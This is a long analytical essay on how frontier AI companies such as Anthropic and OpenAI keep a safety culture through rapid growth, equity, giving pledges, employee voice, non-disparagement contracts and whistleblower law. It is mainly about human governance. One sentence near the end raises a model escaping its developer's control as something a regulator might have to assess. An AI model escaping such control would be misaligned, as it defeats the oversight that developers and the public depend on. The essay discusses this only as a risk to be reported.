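Anthropic's growth in 2026 is close to this example, although published headcounts differ. Amodei put the staff at 2,500 in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at 3,500 in October (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*), and Nolan put it at more than 5,000 in November. The October figure was probably out of date, as was the 2,500 that Fortune was still printing in June. Otherwise, the company hired about 1,500 people in little more than a month. The table shows the share of staff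 who had arrived since February.

| Staff in late 2026 | Nobody from February left | 10% left | 20% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 (October) | 29% | 36% | 43% |
| 5,000 (November) | 50% | 55% | 60% |

The November row agrees with the median tenure of nine months that EconoTimes reported, though Kedrosky may have based his estimate on similar headcounts.

In late February, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. If the November figures are right, about half of its staff joined after that. They may regret the change, but they never worked there while the commitment was in force, so the company broke no promise to them. The forty or so people in the office when Vendrov arrived would make up less than 1% of the staff even if all of them had stayed.

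OpenAI had about 770 employees when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and roughly 3,000 by the summer of 2025, according to press reports at the time. At least 74% of the 2025 staff had therefore joined after the crisis and knew only from stories that employees had forced the board to back down. If a third of those 770 had since left, as SignalFire's retention figure for OpenAI roughly implies, the share would be 83%.

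Averages also hide large differences between departments. Suppose a new engineer works closely with five colleagues. If 55% of her department is new, there is a 5% chance that all five colleagues are new. If the department has grown so quickly that 80% is new, the chance is about 33%. When all five are new, she may learn how the company behaves from people who don't yet know themselves.

The calculation counts people without measuring what they believe. Recruits chosen for their commitment may care more about the mission than employees whose shares have been rising for five years. But even a committed newcomer can't recognise a breach of a norm she hasn't been told about.

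### Reports of strain

Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson answered that Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. This reply is about the company's strategy and doesn't address whether its internal culture had weakened.

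The claim is mild and comes from five unnamed people, and former employees are more likely than others to be dissatisfied. But Amodei's own reported worries lend it some support. In February he said that everyone at Anthropic had faith that their colleagues were there "for the right reason". By August, according to Axios, he was worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, traces an earlier report of this worry to a single source. (Nothing in the article supports its headline.) If the report is right, Amodei, who spends up to 40% of his time on the culture, thought it was under threat within six months of praising it.

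Anthropic has also lost some goodwill among its outside critics. Its early staff came mostly from the AI safety community, so an employee who wondered whether a decision was reckless could ask friends there whose opinion her colleagues respected. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters against having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September, spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Whether or not he and the protesters are right about the company, if its staff come to regard that community as hostile, they will find it easier to dismiss its warnings, including correct ones.

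### Onboarding and promotion

A company that doubles in nine months can't rely on newcomers to pick up its habits through casual contact with colleagues. It could use its own past decisions to train them as intensively as Caja Los Andes trained its loan officers. Each new employee might read the files on three launches that the company delayed, with the evidence at the time, the names of those who objected and an estimate of what the delay cost. New employees should also read the file on a launch that the company should have delayed but didn't, because otherwise the training would mainly teach them that their employer is always right.

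Fore reported that Amodei has asked recruits to tell rival companies why they turned them down. This may also help, because someone who has told a rival in writing that she chose Anthropic for its safety practices may find it harder to keep quiet if Anthropic abandons them.

Promotion is harder to manage than training, because growth creates management jobs faster than employees can prove themselves. Suppose a company with one manager for every ten employees grows from 2,500 people to 5,000, so that it needs 500 managers instead of 250. If it fills the new jobs only from its original staff, it must promote one in nine of the non-managers within months, and most of them will never have faced a decision in which the mission cost money. If it hires all the new managers from outside, half of its managers will have learned their habits elsewhere.

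OpenAI's old career ladder, which required senior staff to hold colleagues to the Charter, was one way to make promotion serve the mission. A company could also ask each candidate for a management job to describe a time she slowed something down, and then check her account with the people who wanted to go faster. This would unfairly exclude some good candidates who never had reason to slow anything down, but it would also show other employees that they can do so without ending their careers.

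### What happened when start-ups abandoned their founders' model

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies is the best-known attempt to measure how long founders' ideas last. Starting in 1994, researchers interviewed founders and chief executives of Silicon Valley technology companies in fields such as software, semiconductors and medical technology. The companies had at least 10 employees, and most were no more than 10 years old. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) described the first 100 companies, and the sample later grew to more than 170.

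The researchers asked founders whether they had a model in mind when organising their companies, and asked the current chief executives a similar question. They classified the answers by what was meant to keep employees at the company, how the company chose them and what kept their work on track. The table shows the five combinations that stood out, with the counts from Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*.

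| Model | Why people stay | How the company chooses them | What keeps work on track | Founders with this model | Chief executives who still had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Belonging ("love") | Fit with the culture | Colleagues and culture | 11 | 7 |
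| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | The boss | 5 | 3 |
| None of these | | | | 70 | 48 |

By the time of the interviews, when the typical company was about six years old, 94 of the 156 chief executives (60%) had the same type of model as the founder. About half had changed at least one of the three elements. The founders' ideas also had effects after companies stopped using them. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) note that a founder's original model predicted how many managers and administrators the company had years later, while the current chief executive's model did not.

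*Labor Pains* also examines how many employees left, using the 101 companies that supplied usable figures. On average 13% left each year. The more elements of the founder's model a company had changed, the more people left. In the simplest version of the analysis, where n is the number of elements changed (from 0 to 3),

√(annual turnover in %) = 2.594 + 0.660n

Baron and colleagues' model predicts annual turnover of 6.7% at a company that changed none of the three elements and 20.9% at one that changed all three, a difference of about 14 percentage points. At those rates, 76% of the original staff would remain at the first company after four years and 39% at the second. The researchers put the difference at about 4 points because they subtracted the predicted square roots of turnover and then squared the result, instead of squaring each root before subtracting. The effect became only slightly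 smaller when they accounted for size, age, industry and other differences between companies.

Long-serving employees seem to have left in the greatest numbers. This matters for a company with a mission, because they are the people who remember what it promised. Companies that had changed more had fewer people with five years' service and more with under six months', even when recent turnover was similar. Baron and colleagues call this "old guard disenchantment", though their data on it were limited.

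Hannan and colleagues followed the companies until June 2001. They counted a company as failed if it closed, disappeared or sold itself in circumstances that commentators described as a failure. Of the 154 companies in this analysis, 28 failed, but none of the 11 with a commitment model did. Changing the founder's model roughly tripled the risk of failure. Among the 42 companies that went public during the study, those that had changed their model without appointing an outsider as chief executive grew in value about 5% a month more slowly, which over three years would leave them worth about a sixth as much. There is reason to doubt an effect that large, since it comes from so few companies during the dot-com boom and crash.

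Another weakness is that the project relied on founders' memories of what they had thought years earlier. Nobody knew exactly when a company had changed its model, so the higher turnover might have come before the change. The later study avoids part of this problem because it measured the changes first and the failures afterwards. But Hannan told Stanford GSB (2007) that companies often changed how they managed people to cut costs, sometimes under pressure from investors when money was short. A company short of money is more likely to fail whatever it does to its culture. The researchers allowed for differences in revenue, but that only partly rules out a shortage of money as the cause of the failures.

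Frontier AI companies probably resemble the star and commitment models most, since they hire brilliant researchers and at least one of them, Anthropic, tests whether they fit. Hannan said that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company grows, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. The turnover figures are consistent with his claim, but they include only one company that moved from the star model to bureaucracy and none that did so from commitment. The companies also had a median of only about 40 employees, so the results may apply better to Anthropic when Vendrov joined than to Anthropic when it listed on the Nasdaq.

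Above all, the project measured how companies treated employees, not whether they served a public purpose. A company could keep its founder's model for decades and still drift from its mission, or become a bureaucracy to protect that mission. For example, it might require two people to sign off on every safety test, a bureaucratic rule that may last longer than the effect of inspiring talks.

### When founders leave, change their minds or are wrong

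The Stanford evidence suggests that founders' departure may matter less than people expect, even though a culture that depends on them seems vulnerable when they leave. Hannan and colleagues found that neither replacing a founder as chief executive nor bringing in an outsider did measurable harm by itself, but changing the model did.

In *Labor Pains*, 57% of companies still run by a founder had kept every element of the model, compared with 23% of those with another chief executive. Some successors therefore kept the founder's culture intact, but most did not. Anthropic hasn't yet faced a succession, as Dario Amodei has run it since it began.

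Investors may welcome a successor who changes things. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx found that replacing founders improved the commercial performance of companies backed by venture capital. Companies that replaced a founder did worse on average, perhaps because struggling companies are more likely to replace one. To separate the effect of replacement from this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which made it easier or harder to hire executives from elsewhere. But a successor might also improve commercial performance by ending expensive safety delays. A board choosing a successor for a company with a mission therefore needs evidence of how each candidate treats the mission as well as the business, such as what they did the last time the two conflicted.

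The founders may also leave one at a time, so a company can keep its chief executive and its founding story and still lose the person who would have defended a particular norm. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led its long-term safety team with Leike. Both left in the same week in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever's co-founders Altman and Brockman stayed at the company.

A founder who stays and changes her mind may disturb staff more than a successor who makes the same change. Baron and colleagues found signs that changing a company's organizational model drove out more employees when the first chief executive was still in charge, although the result was not quite statistically significant. They suggest that her presence reminds staff how far the company has moved from what she promised. This gives staff some power over a founder who drifts, because she loses experienced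 people when she changes her mind. That power weakens once they have gone, because those who remain have less to compare her with, and fewer will leave over her next change.

The hardest case is a founder who is sincere about the mission but wrong about how to serve it. Her sacrifices will be real, her explanations honest and her staff loyal, so the company will show all the usual signs of a healthy culture. If she wrongly believes that the company must stay at the frontier to make AI safe, the trust she has earned will help her lead everyone in the wrong direction. A board that tries to overrule her must expect a revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced in November 2023.

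Companies can test how much their culture depends on one person. A founder could stay out of all launch decisions for three months and keep a sealed record of what she would have decided. If her managers delayed the launches she would have delayed, they have probably learned the principle. If they approved everything, they were relying on her to say no. The test would take little effort, but it wouldn't show what the managers would do if the founder argued for a launch and they thought she was wrong.

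## Pay, equity and pledges to give wealth away

A founder's example shows employees what the company expects of them, but it may not change what they want. Once an AI company's shares are valuable, nearly everyone who works there has equity that could lose value in a long safety delay, which gives them a financial reason to oppose one. Some companies and founders have tried to weaken that motive, mostly by promising to give shares to charity.

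### Why shares make employees less cautious

Employees who earn only a salary tend to prefer a stable company, because they gain little if a risky plan succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that shares reverse this preference, since an employee who would share in the profits stands to gain enough from a successful gamble to make up for the risk. AI developers face little of that risk anyway, because a rival would soon hire them.

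The same reasoning applies to suppliers. Observers believe that much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI consisted of cloud computing credits, so Microsoft both ran OpenAI's servers and had a claim on its profits. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. The chapter therefore counts suppliers as well as employees among its "superstakeholders".

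Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly explains that companies often pay directors in stock, which helps to align them with stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic wanted the trust's members to be "financially disinterested", but it can't ask that of its staff. It has also given them some formal power, through a class of shares that carries votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, people with billions of dollars at stake can outvote trustees who were chosen for their financial independence.

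### When equity outweighs belief, and when it frees people to leave

Suppose an employee would give up as much as $1 million to support a safety pause she believes in, and the pause would halve the share price. If she owns $500,000 in shares, she would lose $250,000, so she supports the pause. If the same shares are later worth $5 million, she would lose $2.5 million, so she opposes it, though she cares about safety as much as before. She may not notice the conflict, because it is more comfortable to find the safety team's evidence unconvincing than to admit that a pause would cost her too much.

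The superstakeholder argument is weaker than this makes it sound, because much depends on whether she can sell. Suppose she sells all $5 million and, ignoring tax, puts the money into ordinary investments that pay 4% a year. She then has $200,000 a year for life, whatever happens to the company, so her wealth no longer gives her a reason to keep quiet, and she can object or resign without worrying about her mortgage.

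Vesting delays that freedom, because companies usually hand over an employee's shares gradually, often over four years, and she loses whatever hasn't vested when she leaves. If her $5 million grant vests evenly over four years and she resigns in protest after two, she gives up $2.5 million. Some people accept such a loss, as Jacob Coxon did when he forfeited equity on leaving Anthropic, but a company can't assume that many will.

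At a private company, even vested shares are hard to sell until the company arranges a sale to investors. OpenAI has moved towards more frequent sales, partly to appease current and former employees, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Frequent sales let staff become financially independent of the company sooner, but they also give everyone a reason to avoid bad news about the company before each sale. When OpenAI's employees revolted in November 2023, they stood to lose a planned sale.

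A listing doesn't let employees sell all their shares immediately either. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that most holders of Anthropic's shares face a lockup, which bans them from selling for up to 180 days. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, adds that many employees can't sell or even donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The share price closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 two trading days later, so an employee with $5 million in shares at the first close had lost about $490,000 on paper. A researcher who wanted a pause in February would have to ask for it while many of her colleagues were watching the price of shares they couldn't yet sell.

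The end of the lockup will be a rough test of the superstakeholder argument. If employees who stay raise more safety objections after selling some of their shares, then owning those shares probably discouraged them from objecting earlier. Resignations would be a worse measure, since many people will leave that spring because they can afford to.

### What a giving pledge changes

A person who has promised her shares to charity should have less to lose personally. If an employee has $5 million in shares and a pause would halve the price, her paper loss is $2.5 million. But if she has already promised 80% of the shares to charity, she was only going to keep $1 million, so she personally loses $0.5 million and the charities lose the other $2 million.

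She may care about that loss too. Let *a* be the value she puts on a dollar for her causes compared with a dollar for herself. The loss as she feels it, in millions of dollars, is then

0.5 + 2*a*

If she gives only to look generous, *a* is close to 0 and the pledge cuts her loss by four-fifths. If she values the charities' money as much as her own, *a* is 1 and she feels a loss of 2.5, the same as without the pledge. So the more sincere people are about giving, the less a pledge changes their incentives.

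Matching schemes can give employees a stronger motive to keep the share price up. According to Canelakes, Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share from a newer employee. Suppose an employee with $5 million in shares pledges $1 million of them and gets the three-for-one match. She keeps $4 million, and her causes are due to receive $4 million. If the share price then halves, she loses $2 million and her causes lose another $2 million. Without the pledge, she would have lost $2.5 million and her causes nothing. She therefore has more at stake after pledging if she values a dollar for her causes at more than 25 cents of her own. With a one-for-one match, the threshold is 50 cents.

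An employee who has pledged to give away her shares should also count the good that pausing a launch would do. If she thinks a pause makes a catastrophe even slightly less likely, that could easily be worth more than $2 million in grants. But she may give the grants more weight because she can see the share price every morning, while the reduction in risk is only a guess. She can also feel generous when she argues for an early launch, because her money would treat malaria patients. That makes this motive harder to recognise than greed, whether in oneself or in colleagues.

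The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's founders. Their pledge to give away 80% was worth $112 billion at the price of the share sale, which implies that they owned about $140 billion and would keep $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. If the price halved, each founder would lose about $2 billion, which would hardly change how they live, but their causes would lose $56 billion in total. A founder who takes philanthropy seriously may therefore want a high share price more for the causes than for personal gain.

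I would not conclude that pledges are useless.

Pledges to give wealth away remove the most obvious temptation, getting rich, and make it awkward for a founder to argue against a delay by saying it would cost him money. But a board that relies on these pledges should still expect the company's most generous people to care a great deal about the share price.

### Which promises bind

The founders could withdraw their pledges, which Anthropic's filing describes as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes. They have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Only concern for their reputations holds them to their pledges. That concern may have some effect, since Dario Amodei has written that wealthy people "have an obligation" to help with the inequality AI could cause, Fore reports, and employees who pledged their own shares would notice if he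 kept his. Pollard also retells a story of Amodei and another founder, Jared Kaplan, discussing which charities do the most good while they were still doctoral students. The company has good reason to repeat the story, but it suggests that their interest in giving long predates their wealth.

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share with no claim on profits, according to the company's filing. They could therefore give away all their ordinary shares without reducing their control of the company. Founders of other companies often put off giving because they would lose votes along with their shares.

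Employees can bind themselves more tightly by transferring shares to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose holder recommends grants. Under American tax law, they can't take the shares back, but they can wait as long as they like to recommend a grant because such funds have no annual payout requirement. A promise to donate shares later is weaker unless the scheme makes it enforceable.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation scheme, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The news site TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares. That ratio implies that around two-thirds of the pledged stock belongs to longer-serving staff. If more than 5,000 people hold an average of more than $40 million each, they own over $200 billion,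 and the pledges cover less than 12% of it, so the scheme does little to reduce the personal cost of a pause for the typical employee. The scheme does cost shareholders money, because the company has to supply the matching shares. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the resulting expense in the figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors.

Anthropic itself also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay groups such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. But it owns the fund outright, so it has not yet handed the shares to anyone independent. Anthropic says this structure gives it flexibility, and it has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political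 donations.

Outsiders may struggle to check how the fund uses that flexibility. It is a limited liability company, which has to disclose less than a charitable foundation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess. Anthropic did not name overseers or recipients when it announced the fund, but it promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the following months.

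Each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares to the fund. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. The fund could then hold 7% of a company worth 50% more, and its stake would have more than doubled in value. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, since the public gets a larger share as the company grows. It also gives a director who cares only about the public another reason to want the company to grow fast.

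Charities may come to feel the same way, because an organisation that hopes for a large gift of Anthropic stock has a reason to soften its criticism of the company. Some of the groups best able to judge Anthropic's safety work are nonprofits in this position.

### Paying people differently

A company can also make its pay offers non-negotiable. Anthropic does this, according to a source who spoke to Axios. If it sticks to that, a star researcher can't use a rival's offer to get more shares when she joins, and employees don't have to wonder whether a colleague got more by bargaining harder. But fixed offers can still be very large. Fore found Anthropic advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for some senior software engineers, before any shares. And because not negotiating is only a practice, managers could make an exception at any time.

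*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers tying employees' share awards to safety. Under a common arrangement, an employee receives more or fewer shares after about three years, depending on results. The chapter suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's trust would judge those results more reliably than a board that might itself drift. It argues that companies probably couldn't extend the period much beyond three years to catch harms that take longer to appear, because recruits would dislike waiting.

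Another problem with paying for safety in shares is that acting safely can lower the share price. Suppose an employee will get 12,000 shares if the company meets its safety targets and 8,000 if it misses them. The company can launch early, miss the targets and keep its share price at $100, or it can pause, meet them and see the price fall to $50. She gets $800,000 from the early launch and $600,000 from the pause. She would earn more from the pause only if meeting the targets brought her more than twice as many shares as missing them. A cash bonus avoids this problem, if the company has the cash.

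The chapter also describes a low-interest loan that would convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. The company could use the money to pay people in cash, and employees who did own shares would have a reason not to push it away from its mission, since the new shares would dilute theirs. Unlike the founders' pledge, the loan agreement would be binding. But few lenders would accept a low return on the sums a frontier AI company needs, and the contract would have to define "abandoned".

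These are the main measures, with what holds each in place:

| Measure | What holds it in place | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | Reputation | They give late, give less or change their minds |
| Employee's gift to a donor-advised fund | Law | The money waits for years before reaching a charity |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's own control and its public promises | The company chooses recipients that suit it |
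| Non-negotiable offers | Company practice | Managers make exceptions, or fixed offers become enormous |
| Gradual vesting | Contract | Staff who want to leave in protest stay for the shares |
| Share sales to investors | Usually the company's choice | Staff avoid bad news before each sale |
| Safety-linked shares | Contract | A higher share price outweighs the safety bonus |

### Whether rewards put off public-spirited applicants

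All these measures concern people who already work at the company. High rewards may also change who applies. Two field experiments with community health workers tested this directly and had different results.

When the Zambian government was recruiting for a new rural health job in 2010, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues randomly split 48 districts into two equal groups (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). Recruitment posters stressed the chance to serve the community in one group and the chance to build a career in the other. The job, pay and actual prospects were the same everywhere, so any difference in the recruits' later performance should reflect who had applied and been chosen, not what they earned.

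The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average. The difference appeared only among the less talented applicants, whom the selection panels mostly turned down. Recruits from the career posters were more talented than those from the other posters and just as public-spirited. They made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

Erika Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) reports a less comfortable result from Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting health promoters in about 300 villages, where the job was new and its earnings were uncertain. Deserranno randomly varied whether potential applicants heard a figure from the bottom of the expected earnings range, the average or a figure from the top. The job itself was again the same.

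Higher pay figures attracted more applicants and made the posts easier to fill. But people who heard them thought the job would do less good for the community, and those who cared most about helping others became less likely to apply. Losing these applicants mattered because the most public-spirited recruits stayed longer and performed better.

The experiments are compatible. Ashraf and colleagues advertised a career, while Deserranno advertised money, and people may read the two differently. The Zambian panels also had enough good applicants to reject selfish ones who looked talented, or at least selfish ones who weren't talented. A company can make up for a worse pool of applicants through selection, but only if the people it wants still apply.

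The earlier arithmetic about culture interviews was based on the assumption that wealth only attracts more people who don't care about the mission. Deserranno's result suggests that wealth at an AI company may also keep away some people who do. A researcher worried about catastrophe might see a company whose average employee owns $40 million in shares and conclude that it is an ordinary technology company. The effect is probably weaker than in Uganda, where applicants knew almost nothing else about the job, because anyone qualified to work at Anthropic has already read plenty about it.

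The sums are also too different for the percentages to carry over to AI researchers. A health promoter's earnings might decide whether she can pay school fees, while an AI researcher may be choosing between two offers that would each make them rich. Supervisors can also count household visits, whereas nobody counts the times a researcher had the courage to question a launch.

The two settings differ most in what people are rewarded for. An ambitious health worker in Zambia could advance her career by looking after more patients, so her ambition mostly served the purpose of the job. An AI researcher's shares, by contrast, may rise because her company skipped a test. Nobody in either experiment faced that conflict, so even the encouraging result from Zambia doesn't show how a company's talented, well-paid and sincerely motivated staff will behave when the safe choice makes them poorer.

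## Letting employees object, refuse and leave

Staff who would willingly give up money for safety protect the mission only if they speak up when the company breaches it. Suppose two engineers notice that a safety test was run on last month's version of a model. One assumes the other has reported it, and the other keeps quiet, remembering what happened to the last person who delayed a launch. The model is released on time, and nobody faces consequences for the breach because the people who could have imposed them never heard about it.

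### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Loyal members put up with more before they leave, so they have more reason to try voice first.

The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because a manager listens more carefully to someone who could leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained loudest, tend to leave first. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways performed badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The most demanding customers switched to lorries instead of fighting for better trains, and the railway could manage without their money because the state supported it.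 Similarly, an AI company that can replace a researcher within weeks hardly misses her work when she leaves, and it no longer has to answer her objections.

Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose conduct affects everyone. A researcher who resigns because she fears a catastrophe will still suffer it if it comes. Hirschman expected such people to hesitate for a long time before leaving and then to attack the organisation from outside, which helps to explain why people who resign from AI companies so often publish an essay when they go.

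### Why few complaints can be a bad sign

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, calls a team psychologically safe if its members believe they can take risks in front of one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss. Her early study *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared eight hospital units. Medical researchers counted the drug errors in each unit, and she surveyed the staff about leadership and teamwork. She expected the well-led units to have fewer errors, but the researchers counted more. The highest error rate among the eight units was about ten times the lowest.

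Edmondson then relied on an observer who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results. The units he found most open tended to have the most recorded errors. She thought nurses in those units were more willing to report and discuss their errors, not that they made more of them. But she studied only eight units, and some of the open ones may have been more careless. In 1999 she surveyed 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer and found that the psychologically safer ones discussed mistakes more and performed better, though good performance may also make people feel safe.

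Given the hospital result, a board should worry if staff reported only 20 safety problems this year, down from 40 last year. The company could find out why reports fell by planting mistakes and seeing what share of them staff report. Suppose it hid ten small errors in its test reports each year. Last year, staff reported eight of them. If they reported real problems at the same rate, their 40 reports imply about 50 problems (40 ÷ 0.8). This year they reported only four of the ten, so their 20 reports also imply about 50 problems (20 ÷ 0.4). The company would have as many problems as before, but its staff would be half as likely to report them. The method works only if planted errors are as awkward to raise as real problems, and a wrong figure in a table is much easier to report than a vice-president's decision to skip a test.

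### Ways to object without leaving

Open debate is the easiest arrangement to set up. When someone posts an objection where the whole company can read it, colleagues with the same doubt learn that they aren't alone. But managers can get used to a dissenter. Hirschman retold a story from the Vietnam War in which President Johnson greeted a doubtful adviser as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what the adviser would say, so they could hear him out, feel that they had considered the other side and carry on as before. A safety researcher who objects to every launch can end up in the same role. Requiring managers to answer each objection in writing makes it harder for them to listen politely and change nothing.

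Anonymous reporting helps people who are afraid, but it protects them poorly when few people know the facts. If only six people saw a test result, a complaint about it is barely anonymous. Anthropic guarantees that at least 200 employees can read the complete text of its Risk Reports, so anyone who quotes a redacted passage may narrow the possible sources from more than 5,000 people to a few hundred. Investigators also need a way to ask the anonymous reporter questions, or they may drop a good complaint for lack of detail.

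A route to the board matters most when the complaint is about the chief executive, who usually has a lot of influence over what directors read. Directors can work around this by receiving some complaints unedited and by meeting the head of safety without the chief executive present, but they still have to be willing to act on what they hear.

OpenAI published its rules for raising concerns in October 2024. When a company publishes such rules, applicants can read them before accepting a job, and outsiders can compare them with how the company treated a particular employee. Published rules are also harder to change after someone has relied on them.

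A right to decline work lets an employee refuse a particular project and keep her job. For example, an engineer who doesn't want to adapt a model for a weapons contract could move to another team at the same pay. She loses little by refusing, so managers learn something when people refuse. If three of twelve engineers ask to leave a project, whoever approved it should want to know why. But refusing, like quitting, leaves the work to people who have no objection to it. The company could preserve some of the objectors' influence by sending the reasons for each refusal to the person who decides whether the project goes ahead.

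### Contracts that bought silence

A company can offer all these channels and still silence employees through the contract they sign when they leave. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The papers also forbade signers to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested.

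Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Under the terms, people who had been at the company longer and earned more shares had more to lose by speaking, and they were also the people who could best remember what the company had once promised.

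Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the agreements, and it promised to remove the terms from its exit papers. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back equity is less reassuring than it sounds, because the threat could keep former employees quiet without being carried out. Their lack of criticism before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had none.

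Anthropic had used non-disparagement agreements too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised the matter there in mid-2024. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had routinely put such terms into severance agreements and into some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He acknowledged that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission. He said the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

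These agreements were milder than OpenAI's, because they tied the ban on criticism to severance, which is extra money, rather than to vested shares, which employees have already earned. Still, Anthropic started removing them two weeks after the scandal at OpenAI broke. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety, yet their own company had treated a ban on criticism as normal paperwork. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. It can revise that promise, as it has revised other parts of the policy.

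In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that bar criticism about risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. Most controversially, they asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company has good reason to fear that an employee will misjudge when to publish and reveal something that helps a thief or a terrorist. But if employees have no last resort, managers can wait out any complaint. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

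### What the law protects

The signatories also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while much of what they feared was legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was partly a response to this objection. Congress has been considering a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which senators introduced.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
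|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of California's rules for frontier developers | Failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger", breaches of federal law, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
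| Whom they can tell | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, and people in the company who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company who can act |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. California forbids contracts and policies that stop covered employees from reporting such risks. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the developer must also share summaries of the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. The law thus makes two otherwise informal arrangements, anonymous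 reporting and a route to the board, mandatory for large developers.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before they passed the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The protections also cover only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. A researcher who trains models and happens to see a bad safety result may not be protected, because managing that risk may not count as part of their work. The Attorney General's office would also need to be able to assess the reports, for example by judging whether a model really had escaped its developer's control. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the office planned to hire an AI expert.

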